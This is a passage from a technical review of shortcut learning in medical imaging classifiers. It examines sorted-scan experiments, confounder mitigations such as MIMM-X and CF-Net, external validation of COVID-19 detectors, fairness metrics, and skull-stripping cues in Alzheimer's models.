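Simulation lets researchers control the confounder, but the disease is artificial. They can instead use real scans and control only which patients enter the training set. For example, from a collection of sick and healthy people scanned on two makes of machine, they can select mostly sick people from one make and mostly healthy people from the other. The network then learns from real disease, anatomy and noise, and the researchers know how strongly the confounder predicts the diagnosis. From the same collection, they can also draw test sets in which the correlation is absent or reversed. Müller and Berens built their chest radiograph experiment this way, selecting patients so that sex correlated with the diagnosis.

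The design has two drawbacks. Each real patient has only one version of a scan, so researchers have no counterfactual pairs and must compare groups of patients or networks trained on different selections. Sorting also discards scans. If a collection holds 250 patients in each of the four combinations of diagnosis and scanner, researchers who want a 90% link between the two can use all 250 in each common combination but only 28 in each rare one, which leaves 444 of the 1,000 patients unused.

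### Field strength and flipped images in breast MRI

*SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) applied this design to breast MRI from more than 900 patients at one university hospital, with about 250 slices per patient. All the patients had invasive breast cancer, so the network had to tell slices that contain a tumour from slices that do not. The researchers left out a buffer zone of slices around each tumour, set aside 150 patients at random for testing, and sorted the rest. In one version, every tumour slice in the training and validation sets came from a patient scanned at 1.5 tesla, and every tumour-free slice from a patient scanned at 3 tesla. In the test set, each patient could supply both kinds of slice, so field strength carried little information about the label.

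The table gives accuracy for a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and a vision transformer, in that order. The first two rows are for random selections of patients.

| Property tied to the label | Training slices | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, 150 patients | 6,490 | 71%, 75% | 77%, 79% |
| None, 400 patients | 19,252 | 75%, 76% | 77%, 81% |
| Surgery type | 7,860 | 70%, 75% | 74%, 77% |
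| Ethnicity | 4,974 | 85%, 81% | 72%, 71% |
| Menopause | 10,488 | 85%, 71% | 71%, 69% |
| Field strength | 9,562 | 99%, 99% | 52%, 55% |
| Vertical flip | 24,138 | 100%, 100% | 52%, 52% |

When field strength was correlated with the label, the networks were almost perfect in validation but little better than guessing on the test set. ResNet-50 flagged 62% of the tumour slices and 59% of the tumour-free ones. (Won and colleagues label these figures as predictive values, but they average to the accuracy in every row, as true positive and true negative rates do when the classes are equal in size.) Ten repeats with different patients gave the same pattern. The researchers add that people cannot tell 1.5 tesla images from 3 tesla images by eye.

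The vertical flip did as much damage, but it is an artefact the researchers planted by flipping the images themselves. The networks classified almost every test slice as tumour-free, which suggests that the test images all faced the same way.

The other properties did much less harm, probably because they are harder to read from a slice. Each property predicted the label perfectly in its sorted set, so a network that could read the property perfectly would have reached 100% validation accuracy. With ethnicity, validation accuracy rose to between 81% and 85%, above the random selections, so the networks seem to have made some use of it. With surgery type, validation accuracy did not rise. The amount of data explains little of the drop in test accuracy for menopause, since a random selection with fewer slices scored 77% to 79%.

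Rebalancing and reweighing also cannot be used on the field-strength version, because the link between tumour and field strength is total, leaving no tumour slices from 3 tesla scanners to repeat or weight. Won and colleagues did not test any mitigation on this version.

### Minimising mutual information on brain MRI

In *MIMM-X*, Fay, Reguigui and colleagues (2025) used weaker correlations and tested a fix for two confounders at once. They trained a network on the central slice of brain scans from the UK Biobank and NAKO, a German population study, to tell people under 51 from people over 57. They chose the training scans so that sex and source dataset each matched the age group in 90% of cases.

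MIMM-X turns each slice into a list of features and cuts the list into equal parts. One part, f_y, serves to predict the age group. Each confounder has its own part, and f_Z is all of those parts together. Like the dependence penalties tested on flat images, the method then penalises any dependence between f_y and f_Z, which it measures by their mutual information:

I(f_y; f_Z) = D_KL( p(f_y, f_Z) ‖ p(f_y)p(f_Z) )

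This compares how the two sets of features occur together with how they would occur if they were independent, and it is zero only when they are independent. A batch of images does not give these distributions directly, so MIMM-X uses MINE, whose extra network, T, scores true and shuffled pairs of features to supply a lower bound:

I ≥ E_true[T] − ln E_shuffled[e^T]

The extra network trains to raise this bound, while the encoder trains to lower it. In the brain experiment, the extra network was updated five times for each update of the rest of the model. One estimate covers all the confounders together, so adding a confounder does not require another estimator.

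The full loss is

L = γ₀L₀ + Σᵢ γᵢLᵢ + λI, with γᵢ = (Lᵢ / L̄)^αᵢ

where L₀ is the error on age group, each other Lᵢ is the error on a confounder, L̄ is the average of these errors and λ is 1.5. The exponent is about 0.3 for age and 0.8 for the confounders. Suppose the errors are 0.6 for age, 0.25 for sex and 0.05 for dataset. The average is 0.3, and the weights come to about 1.23, 0.86 and 0.24. The network has almost mastered the dataset in this example, so that task loses most of its influence and age gains some. MIMM-X also learns a second set of weights, which emphasise some confounders' features over others.

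The mutual-information penalty did not work without these weights. With neither set of weights, accuracy was 46% on matched data and 54% on inverted data, so the network had learned almost nothing about age. One possible reason is the conflict that Müller and Berens faced with their 95% link. If f_y held only the true age group and f_Z only the true sex, a 90% link would give a mutual information of about 0.37 (in natural-log units, with equal age groups), which the penalty would push towards zero. The loss weights alone raised accuracy on inverted data to 74%, and the full method raised it to 83%.

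### Rebalancing by resampling

Rebalancing by resampling repeats rare scans instead of weighting them more heavily. Fay and colleagues repeated slices from the rare combinations until the confounders no longer predicted age group. The table compares this method with the others on the brain slices.

| Method | Matched | Inverted | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.3% | 27.2% | 70.2% |
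| Distance correlation | 96.2% | 41.7% | 73.4% |
| Rebalancing | 91.8% | 81.9% | 87.3% |
| MIMM-X | 84.2% | 82.8% | 82.6% |

Fay and colleagues ranked MIMM-X first because it had the highest accuracy on the inverted set and dropped only 1.4 points from the matched set, compared with 9.9 for rebalancing. But its lead on the inverted set is 0.9 points, or about five of 538 slices. On the balanced set, rebalancing leads by 4.7 points, or about 83 of 1,760 slices. The results therefore support rebalancing at least as well as MIMM-X, and the ranking depends on which test set matters most to the researcher.

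A small drop between test sets is also a poor goal in itself. The version of MIMM-X without any weights showed no drop between the matched and inverted sets because it was close to guessing on both. Balanced accuracy is more relevant for a hospital where the link is absent. The inverted set is better for exposing a shortcut because it makes the shortcut as harmful as possible.

How much computation rebalancing requires depends on how researchers implement it. Fay and colleagues object that it more than tripled the size of their training set, which increases the computation needed for training. Müller and Berens also repeated rare images, but their network converged in 2 minutes on the chest radiographs, compared with 6 for ordinary training, because it needed fewer passes through the data.

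More seriously, copies add no new patients, and neither does reweighing. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) uses synthetic images instead. It sorted chest radiographs so that sex strongly predicted fluid around the lungs, trained image generators on the sorted set and used them to produce the opposite mix of patients. Adding these images improved the classifier on an unsorted test set. However, the generators learned from the same biased data, so they could have reproduced the link they were meant to offset.

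### Slices in place of volumes

SpurBreast and MIMM-X both start from three-dimensional scans but classify two-dimensional slices, which makes experiments on sorted scans much easier. After sorting by field strength, 400 breast patients supplied 9,562 training slices but would have supplied only 400 volumes. Slices also allow large batches, which help when estimating mutual information. Fay and colleagues used 150 slices per batch.

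Slices are a reasonable test for confounds that affect the whole image, such as field strength, because every slice contains the cue. They are less suitable for structural confounds, because a central brain slice shows the width of the head but not its height or how far the scan extends. A network given single slices also can't use the number of slices or the padding at the ends of a volume, which a whole-volume network could exploit.

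Labelling slices can introduce a structural confound. In SpurBreast, tumour-free slices lie some distance from the tumour, so they may come more often from the edges of the breast, where the cross-section is smaller. If so, even the networks trained on random selections could have used the size of the breast in the slice to classify it. The test set would have the same confound, so the test accuracy of 77% to 82% would not reveal it.

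Neither task was a diagnosis of a patient, either. One network located tumours in women who all had cancer, and the other estimated age.

### Race and sex in whole brain volumes

In *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025) trained a 3D ResNet-50 and a 3D transformer on whole brain volumes to distinguish people diagnosed with Alzheimer's from healthy people. The scans came from ADNI, a large North American study of Alzheimer's disease, and measured 256 × 256 × 256 voxels with the skull removed.

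The researchers first checked that networks could read sex and race from the scans, using the F1 score. This score combines precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases found), and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The scores were 0.87 to 0.93 for sex. For race, they were 0.98 for White participants and 0.77 to 0.81 for Black participants, though the test set included only 17 Black participants.

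For the diagnosis, they built two training sets in which sex was linked to Alzheimer's disease and one in which race was. The test sets reversed the link. They also built baseline sets with the same share of Alzheimer's patients but a similar mix of sex or race in training and testing. Performance fell on both sex-sorted sets, and fell more for Alzheimer's patients than for healthy people. Accuracy generally rose for groups that were common in training and fell for groups that were rare, as would be expected if the model had learned a shortcut.

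The evidence on race is weaker, because there were too few Black participants to create a strong link and the drop was smaller. Achara and colleagues acknowledge that the transformer may have missed Alzheimer's disease in Black patients because its training data included so few of them, which could happen without a shortcut.

They also used attribution maps to rank brain regions by their importance to each network. They then subtracted the baseline network's ranks from those of the network trained on sorted scans and from those of the network that predicted sex or race. For ResNet-50, the correlations between the two sets of differences were 0.85 and 0.59 for the two sex-sorted sets and 0.32 for race. For the transformer, they were 0.66, 0.67 and 0.08. These correlations are inflated because both differences subtract the same baseline, so even three unrelated rankings would give a correlation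 of about 0.5. A permutation test that allowed for this was significant for both networks on the first sex-sorted set, but for neither on the second.

*Feature robustness and sex differences in medical imaging* (Petersen, Feragen and colleagues, 2022), an earlier ADNI study, varied the share of women and men in the training data and found no clear advantage for the majority sex. This differs from Achara and colleagues' result but doesn't contradict it, because they deliberately made sex a clue to the diagnosis. Training on more men does not do that if the disease is equally common among the men and women in the data.

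### Mitigations tested on whole volumes

Achara and colleagues did not test a mitigation. Several other studies have tested mitigations on whole volumes, but most of them used test data that contained the same correlation as the training data.

Zhao, Adeli and Pohl (2020) provide the clearest evidence in *Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications*. They trained a model to detect HIV infection from brain MRI. Age was already a confounder in the training data, because the 122 patients averaged 51 years old and the 223 healthy controls averaged 45. They therefore left the training data unsorted and sorted the test data, choosing 122 controls whose ages matched those of the patients.

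CF-Net is a form of adversarial training in which the second classifier, which predicts age, is given data only from healthy controls. Because these people all have the same diagnosis, age cannot serve as a proxy for it, so the encoder can remove information about age without also removing information about the disease. This avoids the conflict that limited unlearning in the SimBA experiments.

On the full group, an ordinary 3D network had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on patients and on controls) of 71.6%, and CF-Net had 74.1%. On the age-matched group, the ordinary network fell to 68.4%, while CF-Net was almost unchanged at 74.2%. The ordinary network detected 36.3% of the younger HIV patients in that group, and CF-Net detected 62.7%. An age shortcut would cause a network to miss younger patients, because younger people in the training data were more often healthy.

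CF-Net's accuracy can depend heavily on which group is used to train the second classifier. Zhao and colleagues also predicted sex from 674 adolescent brain scans, with stage of puberty as the confounder. On a group matched for puberty, ordinary training scored 87.3%. CF-Net scored 88.5% when the second classifier was trained only on boys, 84.3% when it was trained only on girls and 83.3% when it was trained on both. Without a matched test set, a researcher would have had trouble choosing among these options.

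Dinsdale, Jenkinson and Namburete (2021), in *Deep learning-based unlearning of dataset bias for MRI harmonisation and confound removal*, restricted unlearning in a similar way. They predicted age from brain volumes, keeping every fourth slice to save memory. They selected scans from two studies so that the age ranges overlapped by only 5, 10 or 15 years, which made the scanner a strong clue to age. They trained the model to predict age from everyone's scans, but to unlearn the scanner using only people in the overlap, where it gave less information about age.

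Shah, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Confounder-Free Continual Learning via Recursive Feature Normalization*, used regression instead of an adversary. Their method models each feature z as

z = xβ_x + yβ_y + r

where x is the confounder, y is the label and r is the remainder. It then subtracts only xβ_x, so it keeps the part of the feature that follows the label. They predicted sex from 10,686 brain scans of children, again with puberty as the confounder. Accuracy fell from 86.9% to 85.1%, and the difference between the accuracy for boys and for girls shrank from 2.9 points to 0.2. The features also became less dependent on puberty. But the test data kept the natural link between sex and puberty, so it is unclear whether the lost accuracy came from the shortcut or from useful anatomy.

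*Decoupling Disease, Covariates, and Individual Variability* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. Its method splits features into parts for disease, for variables such as age, sex and site, and for individual differences. On ADNI volumes, it distinguished people with mild cognitive impairment from healthy people with 85.7% accuracy, compared with 84.5% for the best competing method. This 1.2-point gain is much smaller than the standard deviation across test folds, which was about four points. The folds also kept any correlations between disease and variables such as age, so a network that made better use of age could have improved just as much.

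A CT study shows how an uneven validation set can hide a shortcut. In *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification*, Johnny, Guda and colleagues (2026) trained a network to detect COVID-19 in chest CT volumes from four hospitals, giving more weight to hospitals where it did badly. Three hospitals supplied similar numbers of scans with and without COVID-19. The fourth supplied 39 with it and 165 without, so a network could learn to associate that hospital with the absence of COVID-19. The validation set had no COVID-19 scans from the fourth hospital, so a network that labelled every scan from there negative would have made no errors on those scans.

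The same study classified lung diseases in men and women, but its training set included only five women with squamous cell cancer. For this group, weighting by sex and disease gave an F1 score of 0.64, compared with 0.46 for focal loss, a standard way of emphasising difficult scans. However, the score ranged from 0.32 to 0.64 as the researchers changed one setting of their method, so much of the gain may be due to chance.

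### Extreme links, missing labels and remaining confounders

Sorted experiments often use stronger correlations than hospital data contain, which can exaggerate the value of a fix. Müller and Berens varied the correlation and measured how much each method improved on ordinary training. On digits confounded by line thickness, the methods helped little until the correlation passed 85%. On retinal scans confounded by the filter, the benefit appeared at about 90% and reached 40 to 50 points of AUC at 98%. But on chest radiographs confounded by sex, several methods already helped at 70% to 85%. The ranking of methods also changed, as adversarial training was competitive on the retinal scans at 95% but not at 98%.

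Müller and Berens defend using strong links by citing a widely used COVID-19 radiograph collection in which almost all the positive images came from one source. Links that strong are plausible wherever researchers merge datasets, but they are a poor model of a single hospital where patients are a few years older than controls, as in the HIV study. Testing at several link strengths would cover both situations and require only different selections from the same scans.

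Sorting also requires a label for the confounder, as do the mitigations tested this way. The breast MRI collection had more than 100 recorded properties, but many were unsuitable for sorting because they had too many missing values or too few patients in one category. The design therefore favours confounders that hospitals record well. Contrast phase or scan coverage may be harder to study, and an incorrect scanner setting in the file header would weaken the correlation without the researchers knowing.

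The hardest objection to answer is that real scans contain other confounders. Selecting patients by one property also changes the distribution of related properties. Women after menopause are older, for example, and scanners with different field strengths can also differ in model, software and protocol. The SpurBreast networks may have used any of these scanner differences, so the result shows a shortcut tied to field strength but does not identify the cue. Researchers can reduce this problem by matching the sorted groups on other recorded variables, but they then have to discard more scans.

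Here too, a network can switch to another confounder after a fix removes the first. An earlier version of MIMM-X, from the same group, handled only one confounder. When the group applied it to the brain slices, once for sex and once for dataset, average accuracy on the inverted set was 45.7%, worse than guessing. They could detect this failure because they had created both correlations and reversed both in the test set.

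Researchers could not build such a test set for an unrecorded confounder. Training a second network on a random selection of the same scans would not reveal the problem either, because that network would learn from the same unrecorded link. Comparing it with the network trained on the sorted scans measures only the harm from the link that the researchers added.

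## The case for testing at other hospitals and on mixed patient groups

External validation means testing a model on data from hospitals or studies that supplied no training data. Unlike a sorted test set, it does not require researchers to label the confounder or even to have thought of it. Suppose a network has learned to associate one scanner's noise with disease. At a hospital that uses a different scanner, or the same one for every patient, that noise does not predict disease, and neither does any other confounder that was linked to disease only in the training data.

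Testing at other hospitals and on mixed patient groups also uses scans that contain many confounders at their natural strengths, as the scans of a hospital's own patients do. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool needs to know how it will perform on those patients. Experiments with planted marks, simulated brains and sorted scans each cover one or two confounders that the researchers chose, so a model could pass all of them and still fail at a new hospital for a reason nobody had tested.

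But a score from another hospital is hard to interpret, because a shortcut can keep working there and a model without any shortcut can still lose accuracy.

### COVID-19 detectors on outside radiographs

Early in the pandemic, several research groups built COVID-19 detectors for chest radiographs by taking positive images from one collection and negative images from another. Any difference between the collections then predicted the diagnosis perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt this kind of detector by training the same network design on each of two datasets. They tested each network on new images from its own dataset and on images from the other. The table gives their results.

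| Training data | Source of COVID-19 images | Source of negative images | AUC, same dataset | AUC, other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset I | 408 images from journal figures and websites | 112,120 images from one US hospital | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Dataset II | 1,596 images from several hospitals in the Valencia region | 96,270 images from one hospital in Valencia | 0.995 | 0.70 |

An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, so the first network lost about half of its advantage over guessing, and the second lost about 60%. Dataset II's positive and negative images came from different sets of hospitals and different years, although the researchers had expected less confounding in it because all its images came from one region.

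The size of the network did not explain the drop, since simpler models showed it too. The two datasets also defined COVID-19 differently. Many images in Dataset I came from publications, which tend to show visible disease, while Dataset II used laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look normal. But the drop remained when images in Dataset II were counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

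DeGrave and colleagues found the most direct evidence of a shortcut by swapping the small left and right marker letters between a COVID-19-positive and a COVID-19-negative radiograph. On the negative image, the predicted log odds of COVID-19, ln(p/(1 − p)), rose from −13.86 to −0.01, a change in probability from about one in a million to about one half. On the positive image, the log odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37, but the network still gave COVID-19 a probability of about 99%. Both changes were larger than almost all those produced by swapping random patches of the same size. The letters therefore affected the network's output, but two images are too few to show how much its overall performance depended on them.

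In an account published by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), Janizek says that existing mitigations do not work when the data source perfectly predicts the diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues note that researchers had combined data sources in a similar way to train COVID-19 detectors for CT.

### Shortcuts that also work at the outside hospital

If a cue is linked to the disease as strongly at the outside hospital as in the training data, external validation has the same flaw as a random hold-out set. A model that uses the cue as a shortcut would score better than one that doesn't, with no drop in performance to suggest a problem.

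A confounder is most likely to recur at other hospitals when illness or ordinary medical practice creates it. Very ill patients keep their arms down in any hospital's CT scanner, but a link between one hospital's scanner and its memory clinic is much less likely to exist elsewhere.

DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to recognise a patient's sex and the direction in which the X-rays crossed the chest, and both abilities transferred well between the datasets. A COVID-19 detector could therefore use either variable at an outside hospital if that variable also predicted the disease there.

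The link with disease must also point the same way at both hospitals, and for X-ray direction it did not. In Dataset I, images taken from front to back made up 40% of the negative source and 26% of the source that supplied the COVID-19 images. In Dataset II, the figures were about 5% and 58%. Learning this link from one dataset would have made a network do worse on the other. Patient positioning is a better candidate for a shortcut that recurred, because the researchers found similar differences between positive and negative images in both datasets.

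They conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the external AUC came from recurring confounders. To do that, they would have needed external images in which positioning did not predict the disease.

### Why a score can drop without a shortcut

Some measures change with the share of patients who have the disease, even when the model makes errors at the same rate. Suppose a model detects 90% of COVID-19 cases and correctly clears 90% of other patients at every hospital. Its accuracy is always 90%, but the table shows how its precision and macro F1 change. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each diagnosis (here, COVID-19 and no COVID-19).

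| Patients with COVID-19 | Precision for COVID-19 | F1 for COVID-19 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 23% | 73% | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| 5% | 32% | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| 1% | 8% | 0.15 | 0.55 |

*PHAROS AI Factory for Medical Imaging & Healthcare* (PHAROS-AIF-MIH) describes two challenges held with CVPR 2026, a computer vision conference. In one, teams detected COVID-19 in chest CT scans from four hospitals, and the final score was the average of the macro F1 scores from the four hospitals.

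Johnny and colleagues used these data, in which one hospital had no COVID-19 cases among its 45 validation scans. The F1 for COVID-19 counted as zero there, so even a perfect model could score only 0.5. Yang, Bui and colleagues (2026), whose team came second, report in *Halfway to 3D* that each of two networks scored 0.483 at that hospital, which corresponds to three false alarms, and at least 0.84 at the other three. They attribute the low score to domain shift, meaning differences between the hospitals' scans. But when they combined the two networks, they scored exactly 0.5, which means the combined model made no errors there.

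Other entrants recognised the problem. *Robust Multi-Source Covid-19 Detection in CT Images* (Pritha, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes the missing cases, and *A Heterogeneous Ensemble for Multi-Center COVID-19 Classification from Chest CT Scans* (2026) reports that this hospital's few cases strongly influenced its scores.

Scores can also fall when the hospitals stay the same. Yang and colleagues' combined model averaged 0.832 on the validation set and at most 0.751 on the test set, although both sets came from the same four hospitals. Judging by the database's total counts, about 23% of the test scans showed COVID-19, compared with 42% of the validation scans. Based on the table, this difference could account for a few points of the drop. Choosing settings on the validation set may explain some of the rest.

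AUC does not depend on prevalence, but it does depend on how advanced the patients' disease is. A model has a harder task at a hospital that sees early disease than at one that sees advanced disease. Labels may also differ between hospitals, as they did between the two radiograph datasets. New scanners can also produce images unlike any in the training data, as Biondetti and colleagues' head CT experiment showed.

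### Several sites, matched patients and prospective collection

Testing at several outside hospitals makes both problems more likely to be noticed. If a model does well at every hospital with one make of scanner and badly at every hospital with another, the scanner is a plausible cause. Consistent results across hospitals that treat and scan patients differently are also better evidence than a good score at one. But the hospitals must differ in the confounder, since ten hospitals that all scan their sickest patients lying down have the same link between position and severity.

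The test hospitals must also be absent from the training data. The CVPR challenge does not meet this condition, because its test scans came from the same four hospitals as its training scans. Bai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Based Multi-Expert Fusion for CT Image Classification*, took advantage of this by training a classifier that identified the source hospital with 91% accuracy. They then used its prediction to choose which models would diagnose the scan. This is a sensible way to win such a challenge, but the classifier could not correctly identify the source of a scan from a fifth hospital.

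Pritha and colleagues also trained their network to name the hospital, hoping that this would produce features that work equally well everywhere. Their loss is

L = L_disease + γL_hospital

The plus sign rewards features that reveal the hospital, which is the opposite of adversarial training. The method's reported gain in the final score was 1.86 points over training on COVID-19 alone, but a test on the same four hospitals cannot show whether the network learned to ignore hospital differences or to use them.

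Matching the case mix, meaning the range of patients and disease severity, addresses a different problem. Researchers can select outside patients who resemble the training patients, or reweight the outside results:

S_adjusted = Σ p_g S_g

where p_g is the share of group g at the training hospital and S_g is the model's score for that group at the outside hospital. Suppose a model detects 95% of severe cases and 60% of mild ones everywhere. If 80% of cases at the training hospital are severe, it detects 88% of them. If only 30% are severe at the outside hospital, it detects 70.5%. Reweighting the outside result to 80% severe cases brings it back to 88%, so severity explains the whole drop. If the adjusted score were still low, the remaining causes would include a shortcut, unfamiliar images and any patient differences that nobody recorded.

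In prospective collection, researchers enrol patients and fix the scanning protocol before anyone knows the diagnoses. Sick and healthy people then come from the same clinics and are scanned on the same machines, which prevents the main flaw in the COVID-19 datasets. DeGrave and colleagues similarly recommend that researchers collect and process training images to match a system's future patients. However, prospective collection does not remove links that the illness itself creates, such as the link between illness and arm position.

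The best way to find a shortcut that recurs across hospitals is to test the model on outside data and group the scans by the suspected confounder. For example, researchers could divide each hospital's scans by arm position and compare the model's true and false positive rates in the two groups, or build a test set balanced for arm position. Both methods require researchers to know which confounder to check. When shortcuts transfer between hospitals, external validation therefore loses its main advantage, which is that it can reveal shortcuts researchers haven't identified.

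### Equal scores for men and women

The other CVPR 2026 challenge tested fairness between men and women. Teams classified chest CT scans as healthy, COVID-19 or one of two lung cancers, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. The final score was

P = ½(F1_men + F1_women)

where each term is the macro F1 over the four diagnoses. Parikh and Feragen (2026), in *Fair Lung Disease Diagnosis from Chest CT*, describe this score as explicitly penalising unequal predictions. It does prevent a large group from swamping a small one, but it contains no penalty for inequality. Scores of 0.9 and 0.5 give the same result as two scores of 0.7. On the test set, Yang and colleagues' 3D network scored 0.756 for women and 0.388 for men, while their slice-based network scored 0.709 and 0.402. The 3D network therefore had the higher average, 0.572 against 0.555, and also the wider gap.

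Equal scores show that a model performs about equally well for both sexes on that measure and that test set. This matters to patients, whatever cues the model uses. But it does not show that the model ignores sex. Suppose a model leans towards diagnosing disease in men and health in women. In a simple test with 100 sick and 100 healthy people of each sex, it might produce these results:

| | Men | Women |
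|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 90% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 10% |
| Macro F1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The model misses three times as many sick women as sick men, but the F1 scores are identical because it also raises three times as many false alarms in men as in women. Comparing true or false positive rates between women and men would reveal this difference, which the average F1 hides.

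Entrants to the challenge handled patient sex in opposite ways. Lu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Priors Guided Lung Disease Detection in 3D CT Scans*, trained one network to predict the patient's sex, then sent the scan to a disease classifier trained only on patients of that sex. This raised macro F1 from 0.822 to 0.848 on their data, although accuracy hardly changed. Parikh and Feragen instead used gradient reversal to remove information about sex from the features. Either approach is compatible with a high score, so we cannot tell from the score which one a model follows.

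Parikh and Feragen's average validation scores were 0.679 for men and 0.691 for women, but across the five splits of the data, the difference ranged from 14 points in favour of women to 11 in favour of men. These results don't establish their conclusion that the model "no longer relies on gender biases". They describe a benefit from gradient reversal but give no scores for the same model without it, so oversampling the rare group could have produced much of the improvement. They also did not report a probe for sex on the final features or a comparison of edited scans.

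Equal scores for men and women would also not rule out shortcuts unrelated to sex. If both groups are scanned on the same machines in the same proportions, a model that relies on the scanner could be equally inaccurate for both.

Unequal scores are just as hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues' 3D network scored 0.725 for men and 0.610 for women on the validation set, but on the test set it did better on women, and the gap was more than three times as large. Kollias, Arsenos and Kollias (2025) report in *PHAROS-AFE-AIMI* that the winner of the previous year's fairness challenge scored 78.3% for women and 62.5% for men on the test set, while the organisers' baseline scored 68.7% and 55.9%. Since several different models did better on women, the gap may come from the mix of test patients or the difficulty of their cases.

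In the training set, 79 of the 84 patients with squamous cell cancer were men, compared with only 12 of the 25 in the validation set. A network that had learned to associate this cancer with men would miss it more often in the 13 women, so the detection rate for each sex would be more informative than an average over four diagnoses. But each woman would change the women's rate by almost eight percentage points, and a network could also miss the cancer in women because its training data included only five women with it.

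### How often researchers test for shortcuts, and what the rules ask

In *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues reviewed 173 papers published between 2010 and 2024 and analysed 37 in detail. They conclude that most machine-learning studies in medical imaging neither test for shortcut learning nor report on it. They selected the 37 papers for their work on detecting or reducing shortcuts, so those papers can't be used to calculate how common such tests are across the field.

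Reporting guidelines cover parts of the problem. CLAIM, a checklist for AI in medical imaging updated in 2024, includes testing on external data. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for prediction models, includes reporting performance in key subgroups and describing how the evaluation data differ from the development data. Both govern what a paper reports, so neither guarantees that researchers run a test that can expose a shortcut. FUTURE-AI, a broader guideline for trustworthy AI in healthcare, includes fairness and universality among its six principles, according to *A Review of Methods for Trustworthy AI in Medical Imaging* (2026).

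In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration published draft guidance recommending that developers test AI-enabled devices on data representative of the intended patients and report results for relevant subgroups. The agency's guidance is not legally binding.

The European Union's binding AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices, to use sufficiently representative data and examine them for possible biases. Kollias and colleagues also point to its requirements for traceability and for oversight after deployment. The high-risk rules do not apply to medical devices before August 2027. Representative data can still contain a shortcut, because a link between arm position and severe illness in the patient population will also appear in the data.

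## When is anatomy a shortcut? Brain outlines and tumour size

Arm position predicts severe illness at many hospitals, but few doctors would want a diagnosis to rest on it. It is harder to judge whether size and shape are shortcuts. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain and cancers grow, so a model that relies on brain or tumour size is using a real sign of disease, though it may still not have learned what its developers intended.

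*Beyond Calibration* (Raythatha, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could detect bowel injury on abdominal CT scans taken after accidents. Foundation models with no training on the task did as well as models built for it. But when the patients without bowel injury included people with injuries to solid organs, such as the liver, the foundation models' specificity (the share of uninjured bowels they correctly cleared) fell by 50 percentage points, compared with 12 for a supervised ensemble. A torn liver is evidence of a violent accident, which makes bowel injury more likely, but it doesn't show whether the bowel is injured, which is what the surgeon needs to know.

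Researchers disagree about whether anatomy is a shortcut partly because they use the word in two ways. In the strict sense, a shortcut is a cue that is unreliable where doctors will use the model. Some researchers also use the word for a cue that works everywhere but isn't the one they hoped the model would learn. Evidence that a model relies on an unintended cue doesn't show that the cue will be unreliable where doctors use the model.

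### Eight versions of the same brain scans

Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, investigated which features of a brain scan let a network recognise Alzheimer's disease. They took 990 scans of 159 patients and 990 scans of 201 healthy controls from ADNI, all made with 3 tesla magnets, and matched the two groups for age and sex. Software warped each scan to a template and scaled its brightness to that of the white matter. These "aligned" scans still show the skull and scalp. For a second version, they used skull-stripping, in which a program draws a mask around the brain and blanks out everything else.

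They then made every voxel in both versions white if it was above a brightness threshold and black otherwise, which removes the contrast between grey and white matter. They used thresholds of 13.75%, 27.5% and 41.25% of white-matter brightness. On a stripped scan, the lowest threshold leaves little more than a solid brain shape. The middle one begins to show the ventricles, and the highest also shows the region around the hippocampus, which shrinks in Alzheimer's disease.

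Tinauer and colleagues cut a published 3D network from 42 million adjustable parameters to 0.3 million, at which point it stopped overfitting. They trained it up to 30 times on each of the eight versions, using ten random splits of the data and three sets of starting weights, and discarded runs that failed to converge. They kept all of a person's scans on the same side of each split. The table gives average accuracy on ADNI and on a later test with Austrian scans.

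| Image | Skull kept, ADNI | Skull removed, ADNI | Skull kept, Austria | Skull removed, Austria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original grey levels | 71.1% | 81.6% | 72.3% | 72.9% |
| Black and white, 13.75% | about 62.5% | 78.1% | 52.5% | 58.5% |
| Black and white, 27.5% | 72.7% | 79.6% | 51.9% | 52.2% |
| Black and white, 41.25% | 78.0% | 81.6% | 69.5% | about 68% |

On ADNI, removing the skull raised accuracy by 10.5 points, and then removing all the grey levels lowered it by at most 3.5 points. Tinauer and colleagues infer that the network makes little use of tissue texture and relies mainly on volume and shape, especially the sharp edge that skull-stripping creates between the brain and the black background. Their attribution maps place most of the relevance along tissue boundaries, although such maps are uncertain evidence of what a network uses. They call the result a Clever Hans effect,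 after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to signals people gave unintentionally.

They also describe the cues as "artificially introduced yet well-established features like volumetry". Volumetry, the measurement of brain volumes, is an accepted marker of Alzheimer's disease, so a network that uses it may not be making a mistake.

### What the outline may carry

At least three causal routes could link the diagnosis to the outline of a stripped brain:

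disease → shrinkage → outline

disease → shrinkage → masking errors → outline

hospital → scanner → masking errors → outline

The first is a genuine sign of disease. Warping every brain to one template removes part of it, but Tinauer and colleagues note that the warp does not fully correct for shrinkage. The disease still causes the second cue, but that cue also depends on the masking program, which might include more fluid where the brain has pulled away from the skull. The third is a shortcut if patients and controls tend to come from different hospitals.

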